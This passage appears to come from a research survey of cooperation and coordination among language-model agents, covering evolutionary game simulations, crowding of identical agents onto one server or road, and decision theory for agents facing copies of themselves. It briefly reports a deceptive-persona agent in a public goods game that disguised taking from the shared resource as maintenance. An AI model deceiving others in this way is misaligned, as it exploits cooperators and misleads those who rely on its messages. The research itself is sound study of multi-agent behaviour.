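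These results change if other strategies are available. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 against tit-for-tat, more than the 30 tit-for-tat earns against itself, so it can invade. Agents that always cooperate earn as much as tit-for-tat when there are no defectors, so their share can drift upwards by chance. A defector earns 50 from each agent that always cooperates, and once these agents exceed 4/9 of the population, a few defectors can invade.

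### Strategies written by language models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models described their strategies in words, and ChatGPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents. Each agent was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and drew a random strategy of that kind for each 1,000-round match.

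Selection followed a Moran process. After every agent had played every other, a copy of one agent replaced another agent picked at random, and agents that earned more were more likely to be copied. This repeated until all 12 agents had the same attitude. When runs started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 4% to 19% of them, compared with the 33% expected if earnings made no difference. When runs started with eight aggressive agents, they took over in 35% to 66%, compared with an expected 67%.

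The 66% came from ChatGPT-4o with the plainest prompt. Its aggressive strategies earned 1.81 a round against one another, while its cooperative ones earned 1.55 against them, so aggression was evolutionarily stable. In a population of 12, no agent plays against itself, so a cooperative agent has only three non-aggressive opponents out of 11. Aggressive and cooperative agents then both start out earning 1.94, and which spreads first depends on chance. The replicator equation would have wrongly forecast that cooperation would spread, because it assumes a very large population, in which cooperative agents would have earned more on average from the same starting mix (2.03 compared with 1.93).

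*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. When each type of agent started in equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2% to 27% of runs. Randomly reversing 10% of actions made takeovers more common for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The prompt also made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies and two thirds of the agents were aggressive at the start, they took over in 12% of runs with the plain prompt and 59% when the model first criticised and rewrote its strategies.

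### From pairs to groups

In a two-player game, tit-for-tat can punish the one agent that defected, but in a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested selection in three n-player social dilemmas with this problem, each lasting 20 rounds.

| Game | Cooperating means | Payoff per round |
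|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying 1 into a pot that doubles and is shared equally | 2 × the share of players who cooperate, plus 1 for a defector |
| Collective risk | Paying 1 towards preventing a disaster | 2 if at least half cooperate, plus 1 for a defector |
| Common pool | Taking less from a stock that regrows | The stock divided by 2n, doubled for a defector |

Six language models wrote the strategies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies for each game, without being given a definition of either word. The strategies were converted into programs, so hundreds of agents could play without calling a language model for every move.

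The simulation has 512 users, each of whom chooses a model and an attitude. The twelve combinations start out equally common. In each generation, the users' agents play four games in random groups of four or 64. The 64 highest earners keep their agents. Each remaining user copies someone's model and attitude, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and 10% of these choices then change at random. A run stops when one combination reaches 75% of the population, or after 200 generations. Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times and recorded the most common combination at the end.

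| Game | Group size | Winning attitude | Welfare at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Exploitative, 100 runs | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Exploitative, 100 runs | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Exploitative, 100 runs | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Exploitative, 100 runs | 20% |
| Common pool | 4 | Collective, 100 runs | 73% |
| Common pool | 64 | Exploitative, 100 runs | 5% |

Welfare ranges from 0% (the lowest possible total payoff) to 100% (the highest). No run with groups of four reached the 75% threshold, so "winning" often means only being the most common.

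Willis and colleagues conclude that the risk of bad outcomes grows as the population grows and as the relative benefit of cooperation falls. But they varied the size of the groups and kept the population at 512. The two conclusions are also hard to separate, because larger groups reduce the return on cooperating. In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 returns 2/n to the contributor, where n is the group size, so the contributor's net loss is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. When they tripled the pot instead of doubling it, behaviour hardly changed in groups whose agents all used the same model, but they report no selection experiment with the tripled pot.

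The common pool is the only game in which collective agents won. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happen to contain only collective agents and do so well that others copy them. Another explanation follows from the game's equations. Suppose that agents either always cooperate or always defect. In a group of four, each agent earns 2 a round if all cooperate, while a lone defector averages about 2.3 over the 20 rounds. But if one agent is already defecting, a second defector makes the stock collapse and averages only 0.6, instead of the 1.2 it would have averaged by cooperating. In a group of 64, one agent hardly affects the stock, and a defector earns twice as much as a cooperator in every round.

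A later version of the paper used only Claude, Gemini and GPT models, with newer versions of the last two, and a different rule for imitation. With 16 games per generation and groups of four, collective agents made up 40% of the population in the public goods game, 19% in the collective-risk game and 54% in the common pool. With groups of 64, they made up 10%, 9% and 20%. Their share was also smaller in larger groups when imitation was weaker or stronger, although in one case the difference was only two percentage points. The prediction that larger groups would have a smaller share of collective agents therefore held up better than the prediction that exploitative agents would always win the public goods game.

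The agents' labels can be misleading. When imitation was strong, only 12% of agents in small common-pool groups were collective, yet welfare was 94%, because Gemini's "selfish" strategies did well together in groups of that size. Willis and colleagues report that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users ask for exploitative strategies. Mistral did better partly because it wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt requested, so the label made almost no difference.

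### Adding messages

The agents in these populations could not talk to one another. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, applied the replicator equation to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with and without messages. All the agents ran on one model, Gemma 3 12B, with a neutral, deceptive or benevolent persona. Each pair of personas played 15 games of 30 rounds, in which 10% of actions flipped at random. With messages, the average payoffs per round were:

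| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral earns** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive earns** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent earns** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type of opponent, so they take over from any starting mix that includes them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues present this as showing that messages help benevolent cooperators. But an all-benevolent population earns 1.90 a round and an all-neutral one earns 2.33, so selection can leave everyone worse off. The result is also fragile, because benevolent agents earn only 0.01 more than neutral agents do against neutral opponents, and they need that advantage to invade a neutral population. When the researchers resampled their games, the benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. Without messages, the neutral population was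 stable in 86% and the deceptive one in 26%.

In a four-player public goods game, messages helped deceivers instead. Without messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round, while the others earned 2.14 each. With messages, it earned 7.13 and they earned 1.38. In half of the rounds in which it took from the common resource, it sent a message that disguised the taking as maintenance. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether cooperators can refuse to cooperate with a particular agent, which is possible in a pair but not in their public goods game. Their explanation fits the difference between the two-player tournaments and the larger groups of Willis and colleagues, and suggests that letting agents talk would not necessarily restore cooperation in those groups.

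### Who gets compared with whom

A larger population can favour cooperation even though a larger group discourages it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five deployed models play another collective-risk game in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

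Suppose that p is 0.9, five players pay 20 each and the sixth pays 18, leaving the pool 2 short. The sixth player can expect to keep 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, and the others 0.1 × 20 = 2 each. The sixth player would have kept 20 for certain by paying 2 more, but it still does better than the rest of its group, so anyone who looks only at that group will copy it.

Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation using the payoffs from games the models had played. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed its share for nine rounds and skipped the last. At p = 0.9, groups chosen by this process reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30, where agents joined random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share.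 Selection switched from Qwen to Gemini in populations as small as seven or eight, because users could then see that members of successful groups earned more.

### From payoffs to adoption

All these forecasts depend on which strategies researchers enter. In the experiment by Huynh and colleagues, removing one of the five models can change the winner. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, that the language of the prompt sometimes affected the strategies models appeared to follow as much as the choice of model did.

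If language models write new strategies in every generation, behaviour can also change without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation and advised their replacements. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. The models may have tended to rewrite strategies in those directions even without selection, and the experiment's design could not rule this out. The simulated-market study therefore includes a control without selection.

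The forecasts also assume that payoffs alone determine adoption. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation omits brand loyalty and the effort and expense of switching, and assumes that users can see what others earn. Including the omitted factors can reverse a result. In a public goods game with groups of four, defecting earns an agent an extra 0.5 a round, but a cooperative assistant could still spread if users valued its other features at more than 0.5 a round.

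Which strategies spread also depends on how strongly users respond to differences in payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the path of the replicator equation unchanged. In a finite population, however, higher stakes strengthen selection and favour defectors. In the later version of the simulation by Willis and colleagues, making imitation 16 times as strong reduced the share of collective agents in small public goods groups from 53% to 18%. Multiplying every payoff by 16 would have the same effect under that imitation rule, so a forecast requires data on how real users respond to differences in earnings.

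The simulations keep each model fixed while its share of users changes. In the first version of the paper by Willis and colleagues, exploitative Claude agents won nearly every run with groups of 64. In the later version, selfish GPT agents were the most common in two of the three games, although the Claude model was the same. The new GPT model may not fully explain the difference, because the prompts and the imitation rule also changed. Real developers can also update an agent because it is losing users, which the replicator equation does not account for.

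## Why do copies of one model crowd onto the same option?

If most users choose the same assistant, many of the agents that share a road or a server will be copies of one model. Copies that receive the same information tend to make the same choice. This is harmless when they should all do the same thing, such as adopt one file format, but some tasks require agents to act differently.

### The El Farol bar problem

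The classic example of this difficulty is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who each decide whether to go to the bar on a given night, without knowing what the others will do. The evening is enjoyable only if no more than about 60 turn up. If everyone forecasts attendance in the same way, their response makes the forecast wrong. They all go if the forecast is 40, and they all stay at home if it is 80.

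If 60 people is still not too crowded, then every arrangement in which exactly 60 go is a Nash equilibrium, because those who go enjoy it and anyone who joined them would not. There are more than 10²⁸ such equilibria, but each needs 60 people to go and 40 to stay away, and identical people with identical information have no way to tell who belongs to which group. If they must all follow the same policy, the best they can do is randomise.

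Arthur's solution was to give each person a different collection of forecasting rules, from which they use whichever has worked best lately. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), Arthur supposes that 70% of the rules forecast more than 60 people for a while. Only about 30 people then turn up, which discredits those rules and favours the ones that forecast about 30. According to Arthur's working paper, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), the mix of beliefs converges to a stable pattern even though individual beliefs never settle. Copies of a language model lack this variety unless their prompts supply it.

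### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured how much work a group loses when its members are copies. In their simulation, server A breaks down and then recovers, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists A as unavailable. Nine agents each have one unfinished job and one round left. A can finish six jobs in that round and server B can finish two. Each agent's instructions are to get its own job done. It chooses A, B or waiting without seeing the others' choices, and a lottery decides which jobs a crowded server accepts. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

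C(m, b) = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

This gives four benchmarks:

| How the agents choose | Probability of choosing A | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator sends seven to A and two to B | | 8 |
| Independently, with the best common probability | 0.74 | 7.40 on average |
| Independently, at the symmetric equilibrium | 0.81 | 7.29 on average |
| Everyone chooses A | 1 | 6 |

The second and third rows differ because the agents are selfish. When everyone chooses A with probability 0.74, a request to A succeeds 86% of the time and a request to B 71% of the time, so each agent would do better to choose A. At 0.81, requests to either succeed 81% of the time, so no agent gains by changing. The group loses only 0.11 of a job to this selfishness. It loses more, 0.6 of a job (from 8 to 7.40), because the agents have no way to take different roles.

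Sending seven jobs to A and two to B is also an equilibrium, but there are 36 possible pairs of agents that could use B, and the agents have no way to know which pair it should be. Having everyone choose A is not an equilibrium, because each agent then succeeds with probability 6/9, and any one of them could switch to B and be certain of success.

Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of each of five models. In one condition, the agents also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job, from which they could work out that it was running again. In another, each agent saw this record and a private random number that the prompt did not explain. The average number of jobs completed in the last round was:

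| Model | No record | Record | Record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record alone, four of the five models sent nearly every request to A. Haiku and Sol chose it in all 216 decisions and Luna in 215, while Opus chose it in 212 and refused the other four. They left B idle and completed about six jobs. Gemini sent 147 of its 216 requests to B, the smaller server, for reasons that remain unclear. No model reached 7.40 without the record either, so the record didn't create the shortfall. It helped Sol a great deal, because without it Sol had sent almost everything to B.

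The prompts did not say that nine agents remained, and an agent that believed there were six or fewer would have had no reason to avoid A. Ezaki and colleagues therefore told Luna and Haiku the number in a separate test. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report (92%, up from 71%) and less often with another (80%, down from 100%), so its average barely changed.

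### Independent choices from the same prompt

The agents ran the same model on the same prompt, word for word, so they all had the same probability of choosing each action. If that probability is close to 1 for server A, nine separate draws will nearly always produce nine requests to A. The agents couldn't have copied one another, because they chose at the same time, in separate calls to the model, and exchanged no messages.

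Ezaki and colleagues checked this explanation in 72 conditions with identical prompts, each with 12 groups. For each group, they used the other 11 to estimate how often agents chose each action, then predicted how many jobs the group would complete if its agents chose independently. In 38 conditions the choices never varied, so the prediction was bound to be right. In the other 34, the predicted mean differed from the observed mean by 0.056 jobs on average and never by more than 0.3. This supports the explanation for mean output, but it doesn't test whether the whole distribution of outcomes is right.

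The rates were measured in other groups in the same condition, not in advance, and they can change over time. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the no-record condition on other occasions with the same prompt, Luna chose A between 27% and 52% of the time. Forecasting later behaviour would therefore need new measurements.

The equilibrium predicted behaviour much less well. It implies that 81% of requests go to A, but four models sent almost 100% there and Gemini sent 32%. Allowing for noisy choices doesn't help, because in a quantal response equilibrium where all agents have the same λ, A's share must lie between 50% and 81%. If it were above 81%, B would be the better choice, and agents that choose better options more often would pick A less than half the time. If it were below 50%, A would be the better choice, and they would pick it more than half the time. Each case contradicts the share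 it assumes, so no value of λ fits any of the five models.

Level-k reasoning fits the results better. A level-1 agent that assumes the other eight will split evenly between the servers would expect to succeed 98% of the time at A and 44% at B, so it always chooses A. Nine such agents complete exactly six jobs. This matches the behaviour of four models, but the match was made after the results were known, and nobody measured what the agents expected. A model that picks the larger working server without considering the other agents would behave the same way.

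### Giving each agent a different number

The private random number helped Sol and Gemini even though the prompt contained no instruction to use it. In an earlier test, Sol in effect used the number to randomise its choice. None of the 150 agents with numbers below 0.7 chose B, while 44 of the 66 with higher numbers did.

The number might have helped just by being in the prompt. To rule this out, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers and gave the nine agents in each group either the same number or nine different ones. Across all groups, each number appeared nine times in both conditions, so the set of prompts was identical and only the grouping changed.

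| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

When the agents in a group shared a number, Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions, or 74%, which is exactly the best common probability. Independent agents who chose A that often would complete 7.40 jobs. Sol's groups completed only 5.12, because 17 of them sent every request to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B. When the agents had different numbers, Sol chose A almost as often, in 158 decisions, but completed 7.25 jobs. Testing agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference, because they would have given the same answers to the same prompts in both conditions.

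The remedy doesn't work for every model. Haiku did not use the numbers, and Luna's small gain could be due to chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not include Opus in this test. In the five-model comparison, Opus had refused 72 of 216 requests that contained a private number, so it completed fewer jobs than before.

Haiku did spread out when the prompt told it to choose B if its private number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, which is slightly above 7.40 only because of the particular numbers drawn. An incomplete rule can reduce output. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B but let the rest decide for themselves, Luna's output fell from 6.25 to 5.25 jobs, because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also chose B.

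Even a complete rule does not reliably reach eight jobs, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies from group to group. The agents would need assigned roles to reach eight every time. The lack of roles also explains why a shared random number did harm here, although a shared signal can support a better outcome in the game of chicken, where a mediator gives the two drivers different advice. If the nine agents had numbered places, one shared random number could determine which two places use B. Without numbered places, all nine agents interpret the shared number as the same instruction.

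Agents given different numbers may still make the same choice if the rule they apply treats those numbers alike. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), the same team gave groups of four agents a task in which the group does best if about a third of its members participate. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated an identification code in the prompt as a large number and participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When all four agents saw the same code, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices.

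Private random codes stopped the crowding, but codes created in the same millisecond did not. These codes begin with their creation time, so they were all different but started with the same digits. All of them fell in the lowest third, and about 94% of agents participated. Explicitly telling agents to choose at random, independently of the others, helped only partly. With a shared code, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous.

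### Telling agents to expect a crowd

Another possible remedy is to make each agent think about what the others will do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

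When agents knew only their own past travel times, nearly all of them changed roads every day and the average trip took 96 minutes. This closely resembles the two-round cycle that the earlier routing model produces when agents react strongly to the last round. A daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded brought the average down to 64 minutes. When the tip came with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

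With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching, if no one else switched. The outcome is far from a Nash equilibrium, yet it lasted all 100 rounds, even though the agents could see their own travel times. Nearly every agent avoided the emptier road, and they often said that others would fill it. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but did not settle on one road.

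The warning worked better when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, agents who didn't get the warning saw plain reports of travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five agents did and 95 when all 20 did. The warned minority tended to avoid the road the others favoured.

Twelve groups of 20 people, by contrast, stayed close to an even split, including the six that received the tip and the warning. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes compared with the agents' 80. An agent that knew the others were copies of itself could treat its own decision as evidence of theirs, but standard game theory does not include that kind of reasoning.

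Showing agents more of what the others have done can also increase crowding. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small Qwen model played a version of the El Farol game. The group's total payoff tended to fall as the copies saw more of one another's past choices, though the researchers tested only one model.

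### Do stronger models crowd more?

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had small groups of language models repeatedly decide whether to request a limited resource. With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% for smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the four agents had each decided by flipping a coin, demand would exceed capacity in 31.25% of rounds.

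Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, and give a formula for its effect. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For nine agents with p = 0.74, this gives a standard deviation of 1.3 requests when choices are uncorrelated and 3.9 when they are perfectly correlated. This larger spread is why Sol's groups did much worse with a shared number, even though average demand for each server barely changed.

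But the comparison with coin flips is unfair to agents whose instructions were to maximise their own payoff. In this game, an agent earns 1 for requesting when total demand is within capacity, or for holding back when demand is too high, and loses 1 otherwise. With four agents and a capacity of two, requesting wins if at most one of the other three makes a request, and holding back wins only if all three do. At the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, these are equally likely:

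(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which overloads the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore behaved much like selfish, independent agents, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

The effect of size is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs differed in personality prompts and in how they added randomness, as well as in model size. The prompts alone had a large effect. In groups of three agents using larger models, with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. The server experiment doesn't show a simple effect of ability either. Sol and Opus, which reasoned before answering, crowded onto A just as Haiku did, but Sol could use a private number and Haiku could not.

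In a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson argues that whether more intelligent agents produce worse collective outcomes depends on the capacity per agent. The experiment used seven very small language models with up to 410 million parameters. When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, groups of varied, learning agents overloaded the system more often than the simplest group did. When there was more capacity, they almost never overloaded it. Johnson describes the simplest group as identical, cheap agents, but each one made a request with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. The result for scarce resources is therefore better evidence that well-chosen randomness reduces overload than that weaker models do.

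### When crowding costs nothing

Unanimous choices are wasteful only if the chosen option can't handle the demand in time. Suppose that n jobs remain, that h rounds are left, and that the servers can finish a and b jobs per round. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

In the original experiment this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs left instead of nine, it is 6 − 6 = 0. With nine jobs and a second round, it is 9 − 9 = 0, because A can finish the rest in the next round. Ezaki and colleagues ran both variants with Haiku and Luna, and neither model lost any jobs once it had seen the record showing that A was working.

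Reducing A's capacity from six to three had the opposite effect on Luna. With the record, the share of its agents choosing A rose from 36% to 91%, and the average number of jobs the group completed fell from 4.71 to 3.75 of a possible five. This happened even though the information was correct and useful to each agent.

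## Can decision theory be rebuilt for agents that resemble those they predict?

An agent that wants to avoid a crowded server has to predict what the other agents will do, while they try to predict what it will do. Each forecast depends on the others, so the reasoning ("I expect you to expect me to…") has no obvious end. One answer is to let the agents play many rounds and correct their forecasts as they go.

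### Learning to predict another learner

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can work for Bayesian agents in a repeated game. Each agent starts with a list of policies that the others might follow, assigns every policy a prior probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. It then follows the policy with the highest expected payoff given its current beliefs. The agents know their own payoffs and see all past actions. The critical condition is a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent gives positive prior probability to the way the others actually behave. If this condition holds, then for any small ε there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, play is within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

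The first half of the proof concerns forecasting. Suppose the other agent follows grim trigger, and the first agent gave this policy a prior probability of 1%. The probability that the first agent assigned in advance to the full sequence of moves it sees is an average over all the policies on its list, weighted by their priors. Grim trigger alone contributes 1%, so this probability can never fall below 1%. Each move that the agent gave a probability of 50% or less at least halves it. Seven such moves would bring it down to 1/128 or less, which is below 1%, so there can be at most six, however long the game lasts.

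But an agent that forecasts actual play accurately can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. A seller may believe that any price cut would start a price war, never cut its price, and so never find out whether it was right. Kalai and Lehrer therefore defined a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent responds best to its own beliefs and nothing it sees contradicts them. They showed that in this kind of repeated game, some true Nash equilibrium produces the same play. Roughly, in that equilibrium the others really would respond as the agent fears.

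### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

Agents that use fictitious play lack a grain of truth. Each acts as if the other drew its actions from a fixed distribution, but both are adapting, and in Shapley's game their play never converges.

Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't help, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose we add agent 1's best policy to agent 2's list. This changes agent 2's beliefs, so its best policy may change to one missing from agent 1's list. Adding that policy may in turn change agent 1's best policy. Each list has to include, from the start, the policy that is best for the other agent given that agent's own list.

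Matching pennies shows how demanding the grain-of-truth condition is. Suppose neither agent randomises and each cares only about the current round. If both had a grain of truth, both would eventually predict the other's choice correctly almost every time. Each would then win nearly every round, which is impossible because one wins only if the other loses.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that the difficulty arises in a large class of repeated games. Roughly, if an agent that considers a policy possible also considers simple variations on it possible, and the two agents consider equally varied sets of policies possible, then the best response to such beliefs is a policy that the other agent can't learn to predict.

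Agents can't always avoid this problem by randomising, because a rational agent is willing to randomise only when it is exactly indifferent between its actions. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games in which each agent's payoffs include a small random element that the other cannot see, so exact indifference almost never occurs. They proved that in some of these games, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's result, because the agents' beliefs in these games contain no grain of truth.

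AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and plans perfectly. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so even this very long list of environments leaves out a world that contains a second AIXI.

### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about programs that don't consult it. Questions about programs that do would need a second, stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The answer is yes if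 the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

That last rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

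Two agents that use such an oracle can play matching pennies. The matcher asks whether the other agent is more likely to play heads than tails, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The other agent asks the same question about the matcher, and plays tails if the answer is yes. If the matcher leaned towards heads, the other would always play tails, so the matcher would always play tails too, which is a contradiction. Leaning towards tails also leads to a contradiction. So both must play heads exactly half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) shows that an oracle of this kind can find an equilibrium of any game with a finite table of payoffs. Conversely, it shows that the equilibria of suitably built games provide an oracle for a limited set of questions.

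The grain of truth now follows in three steps. First, let each agent's list contain every program that can query the oracle. Second, such a program can estimate any probability by querying the oracle at different values of p. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, narrow that range to about a thousandth. The program can therefore average the forecasts of all the programs on the list and compare the payoffs of its own actions. Third, an agent that chooses this way is a program that queries the oracle, so it is already on the list.

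*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) contains the proof. Its Bayesian agents may still play badly if they don't know the game, but agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria. Such an agent periodically picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it can discover when its fears are mistaken. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a computer can approach policies of this kind through a series of guesses that eventually converge, although there is no way to tell when they are close enough.

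In all these results, the agents reach some equilibrium, but the results don't determine which one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may end up defecting forever, depending on their priors and on chance.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents discussed so far choose as if their own move gave no evidence about the moves others make at the same time. This assumption is doubtful when the other agent is a copy. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays a single round against what it knows is an exact copy of itself.

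Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause. The agent can't affect its twin's choice, and defecting leaves it better off whatever the twin does, so both defect and each get a payoff of 1.

Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Suppose that, whichever action the agent takes, the twin's choice matches it with probability q. The expected payoffs are then

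Cooperate: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

Defect: 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

The evidential agent cooperates when 7q is greater than 5, so q must be above 5/7, or about 71%. With exact twins, q is 1, and the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The causal agent defects at every value of q.

A high rate of matching choices is not enough to make an evidential agent cooperate. If two copies each cooperate 95% of the time, independently, their choices match in 90.5% of games. But an agent that knows the 95% figure learns nothing about the other copy from its own choice. It expects 2.85 from cooperating and 4.8 from defecting, so it defects under either theory. Suppose instead that the agent thinks the rate for both copies is equally likely to be 95% or 5%. Its own choice is then evidence about the other copy's. Whichever action it takes, the probability of a match is 90.5%, so an evidential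 agent cooperates. The copies in the two-server experiment also chose independently with shared probabilities, so only an agent unsure of those probabilities could have learnt about the others from its own choice.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues built a general theory on this kind of uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, which includes the other agents but not itself. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about universes, each of which generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it updates its beliefs after each action and each observation.

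To evaluate an action, the agent first works out how probable each universe would be if it took that action. It then averages the universes' predictions:

P(observation | history, action) = Σ w(universe | history, action) × P(observation | universe, history, action)

An ordinary agent would use weights w that depend only on the history. Here, an agent's action also changes the weights, so it is evidence about the other agents even though, in a repeated game, the agents within each universe choose independently in every round.

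Meulemans and colleagues call the link between an agent's policy and its environment functional similarity. Its degree is the logarithm of the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities. For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and that the other player is a copy with probability α and otherwise a stranger who is equally likely to be either. The probability that both are cooperators is (1 + α)/4, and the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4. The degree of similarity when both are cooperators is therefore ln(1 + α), which is 0 if the agent is certain that the other player is a stranger and 0.69 if it is certain that the other player is a copy. The players' choices match with probability (1 + α)/2. The agent cooperates if this is above 5/7, which is the case when α is above 3/7.

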